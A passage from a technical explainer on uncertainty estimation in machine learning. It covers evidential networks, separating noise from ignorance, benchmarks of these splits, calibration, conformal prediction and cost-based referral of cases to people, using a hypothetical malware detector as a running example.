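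These networks are suited to detecting files in a new format. They do not show whether a different solution would have fitted the training data equally well. Distance also does not help when the correct label for familiar-looking files changes, for example when criminals start using a legitimate installation tool to deliver malware.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network uses a single pass to predict a whole distribution over possible probabilities. For each of K answers it gives an amount of evidence e_k, which is zero or more. With α_k = e_k + 1 and S as the sum of the α_k,

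probability of answer k = α_k / S

epistemic uncertainty = K / S

For the coin with no evidence, α is (1, 1), the prediction is 50/50 and the epistemic uncertainty is 2/2 = 1. With 50 units of evidence for each side, α is (51, 51). The prediction is still 50/50, but the epistemic uncertainty falls to 2/102, or about 0.02. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extended the approach to numerical predictions.

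The method needs only one training run and one evaluation. However, the network learns its evidence by minimising a loss instead of counting examples as one would count coin tosses, so nothing guarantees that the evidence corresponds to a number of examples. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the epistemic uncertainty does not disappear even with infinite data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) concluded that such measures are relative rather than absolute. An operator may be able to use them to rank files, but should not read 0.02 as "about 100 examples".

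According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), an evidential network cannot learn from examples to which it assigns no evidence, because the training signal vanishes for them. The paper proposes a modified loss to reduce the problem. Without further measures, such as training on deliberately unfamiliar examples, evidential networks also tend to be overconfident on inputs far from the training data.

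### Training separate parts for noise and ignorance

All these methods derive at least one kind of uncertainty from the model's ordinary predictions. Some newer designs give each kind its own part of the network and its own training target.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, which first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. Five small output networks, called heads, share a language model and each predict the concepts. The variance among their predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. A separate head learns to predict how often human annotators were unable to judge the concept, and its output is the aleatoric uncertainty.

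On restaurant reviews, CREDENCE's aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.785 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.356 for the best existing method. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.) Removing the separate head lowered CREDENCE's correlation to 0.356 too, but hardly affected its epistemic estimate. When the head had to learn the noise from prediction errors instead of annotator labels, the correlation was 0.523, so most of the gain came from the additional labels. The epistemic estimate improved less. Its correlation with errors was 0.287, compared with 0.201 for a deep ensemble.

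In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) go further by keeping the training of each part from affecting the other. They freeze the shared language model and give each head its own projection of the features. One head learns to predict the entropy of the annotators' answers, which is 0.67 nats if three of five annotators choose "positive" and two choose "unknown". The other learns to predict the size of the model's errors.

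On five text benchmarks, existing methods that estimate both noise and ignorance from the model's predictions gave strongly correlated estimates, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.84. The new design reduced this to between 0.05 and 0.08, partly through an explicit penalty on correlation. Without the penalty, 24 runs on one benchmark gave correlations between 0.12 and 0.23, still far lower than those of the existing methods.

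A low correlation does not prove that the split is right. Real noise and ignorance can occur together, and Paplhám and colleagues put the correlation between them at 0.87 on images that were each labelled by about 50 people. A head trained to predict error can also count noise as ignorance, because when a label is effectively a coin flip, even the best possible prediction of 50% is wrong by 0.5 every time. Better evidence comes from two question-answering benchmarks that measure ambiguity from bodies of text rather than annotators. On these, the aleatoric estimate correlated with the measured ambiguity at 0.45 and 0.42, compared with 0.25 and 0.21 for deep ensembles.

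For the malware detector, disagreement among antivirus products could replace disagreement among annotators. The operator would have to use the later scans, because a head trained on first-day verdicts would learn to treat the products' failures to detect new malware as permanent noise.

Bergna and colleagues use synthetic data, so they don't need annotators. They start from networks that developers pretrain on many synthetic datasets. These networks can make predictions for a new table of data without further training. Because the developers generate the data, they know the true signal and noise level and can train an output for each.

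The authors tested the resulting networks by using them to tune the settings of other models, a task in which failing to separate noise from ignorance wastes trials. The best separated network had an average rank of 2.50 among eight methods, against 3.62 for the same network without the separation. It beat the unseparated version on five of the eight tasks, while in a second pair of networks each version won half the tasks. When the networks chose which examples to label, separation lowered the error in seven of ten comparisons, mostly by very little. The method assumes that real noise resembles the bell-shaped noise in the synthetic data.

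For numerical predictions, *HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) first trains a normalising flow, a network that learns the whole distribution of outcomes for an input, and estimates the noise from the spread of that distribution. It then trains a separate predictor with Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the epistemic uncertainty. This avoids the loss that lets a model neglect difficult examples. When the task was estimating distances from photographs, the mean squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.129 for a network trained with the usual loss and 0.057 for the same predictor without any uncertainty estimate. Training took 36 hours instead of 25.

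*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (November 2026), a design for models that handle images and text, trains its two estimators separately and then calibrates them on held-out data.

### Choosing by budget and access

The table combines typical computational requirements with Gillis and Trappenberg's ratings. The ratings are approximate because they are based on studies that used different networks and data. A rating of "high" means comparable to a deep ensemble.

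| Method | Training runs | Evaluations per file | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Calibration | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | High | High | Errors that all members share |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | about 20 | Medium | Medium | Solutions unlike the trained one |
| Last-layer Laplace | None beyond the existing model | 1 | Low | Medium | Uncertainty about the features |
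| SNGP | 1, with a modified design | 1 | Medium to high | Medium to high | Solutions unlike the trained one |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | Medium to high | Medium | A meaningful absolute scale |

An operator who rents a model and receives only its probabilities can calculate the total entropy but cannot split it into noise and ignorance. For language models, the operator can also use some methods that sample several answers. An operator who has the weights but no budget for retraining can use Monte Carlo dropout if the network contains dropout layers, or last-layer Laplace if the training data are also available. *Evidential Transformation Network* describes a way to convert an existing model into an evidential one.

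SNGP is a reasonable first choice if the budget covers only one training run and answers must be fast. If the budget covers five training runs, a deep ensemble has the best record. A separate head for noise is worth adding to either method when several people have labelled each example. The best choice also depends on the task, as Paplhám and colleagues found when they compared 14 methods.

The imagined detector is small enough to run as an ensemble of five. To save computation, the operator could run one member on all 10,000 files and the other four only on the 500 it is least certain about, which takes 12,000 evaluations a day instead of 50,000. But then the other four would never run on files that the first one misclassified with confidence.

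## Checking whether the split can be trusted

An operator can compare a model's total uncertainty with its actual errors. The split into noise and ignorance is harder to check, because an error alone does not show which of the two caused it.

### A benchmark with known answers

In August 2026, Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on problems where they knew the right split. They kept the inputs from 13 real data tables on subjects such as wine, concrete and diamonds, but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones. For each task, they drew a function at random from a known family, calculated its value for every row and added noise of a known variance. Each method then learned from 336 to 4,771 noisy examples.

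The researchers knew the family and the noise, so they could work out which functions remained plausible after those examples. They stored 1,000 of these functions per task and used them to calculate the true epistemic uncertainty under the posterior-risk definition, which includes the deployed model's bias. The variance of the added noise was the true aleatoric uncertainty. When they checked the calculation, the central 90% of the plausible values contained the true value 90% of the time.

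The tasks used three families of functions, four patterns of noise and two patterns of coverage, one of which left the outer fifth of the inputs without training examples. This made 13 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 312 tasks, and the researchers ran each ten times.

The methods' uncertainty estimates had rank correlations with the true values of 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. If the values followed bell curves, a method with a correlation of 0.69 would put about 75% of pairs of inputs in the right order, and one with a correlation of 0.16 would do so for about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

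The variational latent Gaussian process (VLGP) and a version of SNGP, the distance-aware network, did best on both measures. VLGP fits one Gaussian process to the outcome and another to the noise, while this version of SNGP has an extra output for the noise. An evidential network and a method that trains a second network to predict the first one's errors did worst.

The epistemic estimates mostly followed the spread of plausible functions and missed the deployed model's bias. They were only weakly related to the model's distance from the true function. A low epistemic estimate is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right.

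The same methods ranked highest and lowest for all three families of functions, although tree-based methods rose about four places when the true function was also tree-based. Adding SNGP's limit on stretching to four other methods that use a single network's features raised their epistemic correlations by 0.10 to 0.11, but adding it to deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout did not help. The benchmark covers only numerical predictions from tables with at most 21 input columns, so its ranking may not hold for a malware classifier.

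### When the two estimates rise and fall together

Two estimates are entangled when they rise and fall together more than the quantities they measure do. In the extreme case, a method would return total uncertainty for both estimates. Each estimate might still correlate well with its target, so good correlations alone do not show that a method separates noise from ignorance.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, traced part of the problem to the entropy formula. It averages the noise over everything the model considers possible, so the noise estimate depends on what the model doesn't know. For the earlier coin of unknown bias, the true noise could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats. The formula counts the average, 0.5 nats, as noise and leaves only 0.193 nats for ignorance, even though the model knows nothing about the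 coin's bias.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) measured the rank correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates on ImageNet. For twelve methods, it was between 0.78 and 0.99. They accepted that some correlation was inevitable, because ambiguous images were also scarcer in the training data, but put the inevitable correlation at 0.45 or less. They concluded that the formulas had failed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

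De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues later qualified that conclusion in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024, revised February 2026). They point out that if noise and ignorance really occur together, accurate estimates of them must correlate too. Wizgall and colleagues could measure this and found a correlation of 0.42 between the true noise and the true spread.

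One reason is that noisy examples provide less information about the underlying function. If ten timings of similar files each have a noise variance of 4, their average has a variance of 0.4, which measures our ignorance of the true mean. Doubling the noise variance to 8 also doubles the variance of the average, to 0.8.

A fairer measure of entanglement is therefore the correlation between a method's estimates minus the correlation between the true values. The table gives rounded results for six of the methods.

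| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, counting only spread as ignorance | Excess, counting the model's bias as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.40 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| SNGP with a noise output | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | +0.08 | +0.24 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Evidential boosted trees | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

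Most methods show little excess when ignorance is defined as spread alone, which is what they try to estimate. The evidential methods are an exception, and their formulas help explain why. For numerical predictions, their epistemic estimate is the aleatoric estimate divided by another learned number, ν, so the two share a factor. The training outcomes constrain the sum of the two estimates, but many values of ν fit those outcomes equally well.

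Low entanglement does not make the estimates accurate. The deep ensemble has the lowest excess in the table, but SNGP's estimates follow the true values more closely. The true correlation can also vary widely between datasets, so 0.42 is not a target for other data. Paplhám and colleagues report 0.87 for images that many people had labelled.

### What a small ensemble cannot report

An ensemble's size also restricts the estimates it can give. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, September 2026) shows that with a finite number of members, some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic values cannot occur, whatever the members predict.

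Suppose five members judge whether a file is malicious. If the aleatoric part is zero, every member is certain, so the average probability can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. The epistemic part is then exactly 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. To get a value in between, at least one member must be unsure, which adds some aleatoric uncertainty. For an average below 20%, the smallest possible addition occurs when four members are certain that the file is harmless and the fifth gives it a probability s of being malicious. Then

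aleatoric part = H(s) / 5

total uncertainty = H(s/5)

where H(s) is the entropy of a prediction split between s and 1 − s. Since H(s) is at most ln 2, the aleatoric part along this boundary is at most ln(2)/5, or 0.139 nats. For N members the limit is log(2)/N, using natural logarithms.

| Fifth member's probability | Average probability | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Largest possible epistemic share |
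|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.139 | 0.186 | 57% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.065 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.0112 | 0.0032 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 17% |

Each row shows the strongest disagreement that five members can have at that average. Whenever the average probability is below about 7%, the formula always gives a larger value for noise than for ignorance. This could affect most of the imagined detector's files, since 99% of them are harmless. It would also affect a malicious file that one member rates at 30% and the other four at zero, even though the members could hardly disagree more at an average of 6%.

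The same limit helps to explain epistemic collapse, in which the epistemic estimate shrinks as models grow, even though the training data are still limited. Larger networks tend to make more confident predictions, which moves them down the table. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million parameters, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest. Accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images also improved, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean a model is worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

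Christensen and colleagues present the limit as only one cause of the collapse. They also cite Andreas Kirsch's proposal that a large network behaves like an ensemble, averaging many internal predictors, so separately trained networks disagree less.

Adding members relaxes the limit. If one member of ten gives a probability of 1% and the rest give zero, the epistemic share is 29%, compared with 22% for one member of five. Larger ensembles also give higher estimates of epistemic uncertainty because measuring disagreement around a small ensemble's own mean understates, on average, the disagreement among all the networks that training could have produced.

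A jackknife correction reduces this bias without running any more models. It leaves out each member in turn and replaces the total uncertainty with

N H(p̄) − ((N − 1)/N) Σ H(p̄₋ₘ)

where p̄₋ₘ is the average without member m. For the earlier ensemble that gave probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the correction raises the epistemic part from 0.050 to 0.062 nats. It is approximate, and can still leave some bias in small ensembles.

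Christensen and colleagues proved where the boundary lies when there are two possible answers. If two members are unsure, shifting a little probability from one to the other can reduce the aleatoric part without changing the average, so at most one member is unsure on the boundary. For three or more answers, they proved that the curves with one unsure member stay within log(2)/N. It is still a conjecture that these curves form the boundary, though it agrees with their simulations and trained networks.

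### Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a test

Real datasets don't include true uncertainties, so researchers often test epistemic estimates on a proxy task. They mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and check whether the unfamiliar ones get higher estimates. The usual score is ROC AUC, which here is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher estimate than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

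Wizgall and colleagues examined this test by training models on eleven chemical and physical measurements of white wines, then testing them on red wines and new white ones. The best methods scored about 0.98, but so did a simple measure of distance from the centre of the training data, because most red wines have measurements far from those of the white ones.

To remove this shortcut, the researchers sorted the wines into 20 bands by distance and kept equal numbers of red and white in each band. About 134 of each colour remained.

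| Score used to pick out red wines | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP with a noise output | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Distance alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained to tell red from white | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The two methods that led the benchmark fell almost to chance, although the trained classifier could still easily tell the matched wines apart. The wines differed in unusual combinations of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity.

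An epistemic estimate can be accurate and still detect poorly. In the tasks where the researchers could calculate the true spread exactly, it was only 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines as for the white ones, and it scored just 0.643 as a detector. The deep ensemble reproduced this rise, with a ratio of 1.49, while VLGP's ratio was 1.05 and SNGP's was 0.85. Among the white wines, however, VLGP followed the true spread far better than the deep ensemble did, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.37 after allowing for distance.

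The wine test uses a single pair of datasets and a small matched sample, but it still shows that one detection score cannot measure how accurate an epistemic estimate is. The split may not even help with detection. Christensen and colleagues found that the aleatoric estimate often detected unfamiliar images better than the epistemic one did. Aldomà and colleagues found the same when they ranked a mixture of familiar photographs and house numbers. In the wine test, however, adding the aleatoric estimate to the epistemic one made detection worse for most neural networks.

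An operator who wants to detect unfamiliar files should therefore test detection directly, on more than one kind of unfamiliar file. For the malware detector, one test set could contain files in a new format, and another could contain new malware whose features are no further from the training data than those of ordinary files.

### Checks an operator can run

An operator can check the split by deliberately varying the amount of noise or ignorance and seeing which estimate changes. De Jong and colleagues do this in two experiments.

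1. **Remove training data.** Retrain the model on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the examples, keeping the proportions of the classes the same. Make more passes through the smaller sets, so that the model does not end up undertrained. The epistemic estimate should fall as the data increase, and the aleatoric estimate should stay level.
2. **Add label noise.** Shuffle the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. The aleatoric estimate should rise, and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly level except at the extremes.

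The second experiment also gives a rough check on the size of the aleatoric estimate. If half the training files are malicious, shuffling 10% of the labels makes about 5% of all labels wrong. The aleatoric estimate for a file that was clear-cut before the shuffle should then be about 0.20 nats, the entropy of a 95/5 prediction. The epistemic estimate may also rise a little, since the model learns less from noisier examples, so only a large rise is a warning sign.

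De Jong and colleagues combine the results in one score, using the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in for the true change in uncertainty:

error = ¼ ( |r(A, noise) − 1| + |r(E, data) − 1| + |r(A, data)| + |r(E, noise)| )

A and E are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, and each r is the correlation between an estimate and the loss of accuracy when the operator adds noise or removes data. A perfect split scores 0. A method that returned total uncertainty as both estimates would score 0.5, because the first two terms would be right and the last two completely wrong.

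A deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet scored 0.248 with the standard entropy split. Its epistemic estimate passed both experiments, with a correlation of 0.97 when data were scarce and 0.02 when labels were noisy. Its aleatoric estimate responded correctly to noise but also changed with the amount of data, with a correlation of magnitude 0.95. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, even though the labels were no noisier.

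Starting from a pretrained model made the split worse. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three networks that started from the same pretrained weights scored 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch. The pretrained ensemble did slightly worse than simply returning total uncertainty for both parts of the split. An operator who adapts an existing model should therefore run the checks on the adapted model rather than rely on published results for models trained from scratch.

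For the imagined detector, the full set of checks needs 17 different training sets, since both experiments share the set with complete data and clean labels. With five members per ensemble, that makes 85 training runs. Testing only a few well-spaced settings would take less computation and should still reveal a large failure.

These experiments test averages over a whole dataset, and de Jong and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee a correct split for an individual input. A more local check is to leave one malware family out of the training data. The epistemic estimate should rise for that family and stay about the same for the others. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that changing the model or its features can change which uncertainty counts as noise and which as ignorance, so the operator should repeat the checks after either change.

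If the epistemic estimate passes but the aleatoric one fails, the operator can still use the epistemic estimate to choose which files to label, but a high aleatoric estimate would not be a good reason to stop collecting data. If both fail, total uncertainty is the safer guide.

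## Calibrating confidence and deciding when to refer a case to a person

The operator needs to check that the detector's confidence is calibrated before using it to decide which files an analyst should see. If it is calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 verdicts given with 90% confidence should be right.

### Measuring calibration error

Individual verdicts are either right or wrong, so the operator has to compare confidence with accuracy in groups. The usual method sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

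expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. The table gives illustrative numbers for one day of the imagined detector's verdicts, of which 105 are wrong (6 missed malicious files and 99 false alarms). Confidence is the probability the detector assigns to whichever verdict it gives.

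| Confidence | Files | Average confidence | Share right | Gap in points | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 0.10 |
| 70–90% | 100 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.10 |
| 90–99% | 300 | 97% | 95% | 2 | 0.06 |
| 99–100% | 9,500 | 99.99% | 99.89% | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The overall calibration error is only 0.35 percentage points, but the detector is overconfident by 10 points on the 200 files with the lowest confidence, which are the files an operator is most likely to refer. These files barely affect the overall error because 95% of the files are easy. The operator should therefore check the error in each confidence bin as well as the overall error.

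A low calibration error also doesn't show that confidence is informative. A detector that gave every verdict 98.95% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the 105 errors. Wide bins can hide miscalibration too, because overconfident and underconfident verdicts in the same bin cancel out.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct confidence after training. It divides the model's raw scores z by one number T before turning them into probabilities:

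p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

The operator chooses the temperature T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out labelled files. A T above 1 reduces confidence. With two possible answers and T = 2, a prediction of 99% falls to 91% and one of 73% falls to 62%.

Temperature scaling changed the confidence of both predictions but not their order. If the operator refers the 100 least confident files each day, it will not change which files those are when there are only two possible answers, though it can change the order a little when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested three image classifiers of different sizes on a dataset with 100 classes. Temperature scaling consistently reduced calibration error but hardly improved the choice of which cases to leave unanswered. Ensembles of five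 networks improved that choice most, because averaging several models can move a wrong answer down the confidence ranking.

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence score with a single temperature, T, so it can't correct both overconfidence on one malware family and underconfidence on another. Histogram binning is more flexible, but it gives every file in a bin the same confidence, so choosing which of those files to refer to a person becomes arbitrary.

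Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the detector's errors, to find out whether the ranking could be better. If the second model predicts those errors better than the detector's own confidence does, the confidence is missing information that was in the files.

### Split conformal prediction

A system can also express uncertainty by returning several answers. Split conformal prediction builds prediction sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate, whatever model produced the probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure for a target error rate α:

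1. Hold out n labelled cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave the true answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way, and return each one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

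Suppose a companion model assigns malicious files to families, and the operator holds out 999 labelled files. With a 10% error target, the cut-off is the 900th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every family with a probability of at least 15%. A file with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% gets a set of two families, and a file with 95% on one family gets a set of one.

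A 10% error target would be a poor choice for the detector itself. It is already right 98.95% of the time, so the procedure would have to return an empty set for about 9% of files to bring coverage down to 90%. For a model with only two answers, the error target should be lower than the model's ordinary error rate.

For numerical predictions, the score can be the size of the error divided by the model's estimate of its typical error. Suppose the review-time model predicts 10 minutes for a file, with a typical error of 2.4 minutes, and the cut-off is 1.8. The interval is 10 ± 1.8 × 2.4, or about 5.7 to 14.3 minutes. Dividing by the typical error makes the interval wider for files whose review times are harder to predict.

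The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets may then be too large to be useful. If the scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of answers, large enough to contain the true one 90% of the time.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee depends on one assumption, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines this as meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. So are files drawn at random without replacement from a fixed collection, although those draws are not independent.

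The proof starts with 999 calibration scores and one new score. If every order of these 1,000 scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank. The set contains the true answer when the new score is among the 900 smallest, which has a probability of 900/1,000. Ties can only raise this probability.

A deployed detector can easily break the assumption. If analysts label only the files the detector refers to them, those files are harder than average and do not represent the rest. Last month's files may not represent this month's. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) shows that coverage can fall drastically when an attacker makes imperceptible changes to the inputs.

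### Average and per-case coverage

A 90% guarantee holds on average over all cases. Only 1% of the detector's files are malicious, so the sets could contain the right answer for 91% of harmless files and none of the malicious ones and still reach 90% overall.

The operator can prevent this failure by calibrating each class separately, so that the cut-off for each answer, "malicious" or "harmless", comes only from calibration files of that class. The guarantee then applies to each class, but the operator needs enough examples of both. At 100 malicious files a day, it would take ten days to receive 999 of them, and someone would have to identify them all.

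Calibrating separately also works for groups that the operator can recognise in advance, such as file formats, but it cannot be extended to every individual file. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) states that exact coverage for each case is impossible in general without strong assumptions about the data.

An operator can still look for places where coverage fails. Comparing coverage between groups is simple but needs many cases. In a group of 50 files with a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so a result of 84% could easily be chance. Braun and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict, from a case's features, whether its prediction set will contain the true answer. If coverage were 90% everywhere, no classifier could do better than predicting 90% every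 time. If a classifier does better on cases it was not trained on, coverage varies, and the size of the improvement gives a conservative estimate of how much. In an artificial example with a standard conformal method, coverage differed from the target by an estimated average of 7.6 percentage points.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration samples that the operator might have drawn. By chance, one set of 999 files may contain more difficult cases than another, which gives a higher cut-off and higher coverage. When cases are independent and scores have no ties, true coverage follows a known distribution, Beta(900, 100) in this example. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is

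√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,001) = 0.0095

or about one percentage point. True coverage will therefore usually be between 88% and 92%. With 99 calibration cases the standard deviation is about 3 points, and with 9,999 it is about 0.3. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

An operator who wants to be fairly sure of reaching 90% coverage can use a higher score as the cut-off. The 916th smallest of 999 scores gives an average coverage of 91.6% and about a 96% chance that true coverage is at least 90%.

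### The referral rule

Prediction sets and probabilities describe uncertainty, but whether a case is worth a person's time also depends on costs. The basic rule is to refer a case when

chance of error × cost of the error > cost of review

Errors often differ in cost, so the operator should work out the expected cost of each automatic action and compare the lowest with the cost of review. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a malicious file costs $1,000, blocking a harmless one costs $50, and a ten-minute review by an analyst costs $10. If p is the probability that a file is malicious, releasing it has an expected cost of $1,000 × p and blocking it has an expected cost of $50 × (1 − p).

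| Probability that the file is malicious | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of blocking | Cheapest action | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 | $49.75 | Release | None |
| 2% | $20 | $49 | Refer | $10 |
| 5% | $50 | $47.50 | Refer | $37.50 |
| 50% | $500 | $25 | Refer | $15 |
| 85% | $850 | $7.50 | Block | None |

Review has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that a file is malicious, is between 1% and 80%. The file with a 5% chance of being malicious benefits more from review than the 50/50 file, even though its entropy is lower (0.20 nats versus 0.693). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise notes that the best referral rule does not simply pick the most uncertain cases.

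This rule uses the probabilities themselves and not just their order, so calibration matters even though it doesn't affect which files are selected under a fixed daily quota. If the detector gives a file a 0.5% chance of being malicious and the true chance is 2%, the operator releases a file that should have gone to an analyst.

The calculation assumes that the analyst is always right. If analysts make mistakes on a type of file, the operator has to add the expected cost of those mistakes to the cost of review. If mistakes on the 50/50 file would cost $20 on average, review would cost $30 in total, and blocking it, at $25, would be cheaper. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the same point about ambiguous cases, where referral helps only if the expert does better than the model.

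### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows the risk and coverage at every possible referral threshold. Coverage here is the share of cases that the system answers itself, not the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer. Risk is the error rate among the cases it answers. To draw the curve, the operator sorts labelled test cases by confidence, removes the least confident ones step by step, and calculates the error rate among the remaining cases after each step.

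The calibration table gives four points on the detector's curve. The last two columns show an ideal ranking that refers every wrong verdict before any correct one.

| Files referred | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate | Errors left, ideal ranking | Error rate, ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 105 | 1.05% | 105 | 1.05% |
| 100 | 99% | 55 | 0.56% | 5 | 0.05% |
| 200 | 98% | 25 | 0.26% | 0 | 0% |
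| 500 | 95% | 10 | 0.11% | 0 | 0% |

The first 100 referrals remove 50 errors, while the last 300 remove only 15. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between the actual and ideal curves to noise in the outcomes, a model that is too simple, poor ranking, small test samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. In their experiments, the gap grew as the inputs moved further from the training data. On those inputs, the cases the models answered confidently were no longer reliably the easy ones.

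The curve weights every error equally, so a missed malicious file counts the same as a false alarm. If one kind of error is worse than another, an operator can plot expected cost instead of the error rate. The curve also depends on the uncertainty estimate and the referral rule, so *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a paper on outlining regions in images, compares all six combinations of two uncertainty methods and three referral rules.

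*Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing* (2026) provides evidence that referring only a few cases can help. On artificial benchmarks, withholding a fairly small share of predictions reduced the expected cost of decisions. The paper also applies the method to real reports about medical devices.

### Acting on noise and ignorance

If the split of uncertainty into noise and ignorance has passed its checks, it can help the operator decide what to do with an uncertain file. If most of the uncertainty comes from noise, the operator can repeat the measurement or ask a reviewer to judge a question that the data cannot settle. If most of it comes from the model's ignorance, new labels or a better model can help with later files, but not in time for the current one. An analyst may still need to examine that file, and the analyst's verdict can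 then become a training label.

There is limited evidence that acting on the split between noise and ignorance improves results. Mukherjee and colleagues tested CREDENCE, the text classifier that first predicts concepts such as good service, by replacing its five most uncertain concept predictions with the correct values. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.9 percentage points over two datasets when they chose the concepts by noise, and by 4.3 points when they chose them by ignorance.

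These numbers are hard to apply. One dataset had only four concepts, so correcting five should have corrected all of them, however the researchers chose which to correct. The other had no record of annotator disagreement to check the noise estimate against. The experiment also supplied correct values for ambiguous concepts, which a real reviewer might not be able to do.

The same researchers divided restaurant reviews into four groups, using the median of each estimate as the boundary.

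| Ignorance | Noise | Suggested action | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answer automatically | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect more training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to a person | 85.7% |
| High | High | Decline to answer | 65.3% |

The model was most accurate on the group that the scheme sends to a person. Mukherjee and colleagues justify this by saying that people may legitimately disagree about such reviews. An operator who wants people to catch the model's errors should send them the high-ignorance groups first.

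The reason a system is uncertain may also affect what it should show a reviewer. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines about AI systems that would prescribe on their own. For a case with several reasonable treatments, 71.0% wanted the system to show the competing options and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. For a case unlike those the system had learned from, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. The survey measured preferences rather than patient outcomes, and most respondents came from a single hospital system.

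About two-thirds (67.4%) of the same clinicians would not permit AI prescribing without calibrated referral. They also rated patient safety on a five-point scale, relative to a system that never refers cases. Calibrated referral averaged 3.71 and uncalibrated referral 2.06, which suggests they considered uncalibrated referral less safe than no referral.

### Reviewers' time and attention

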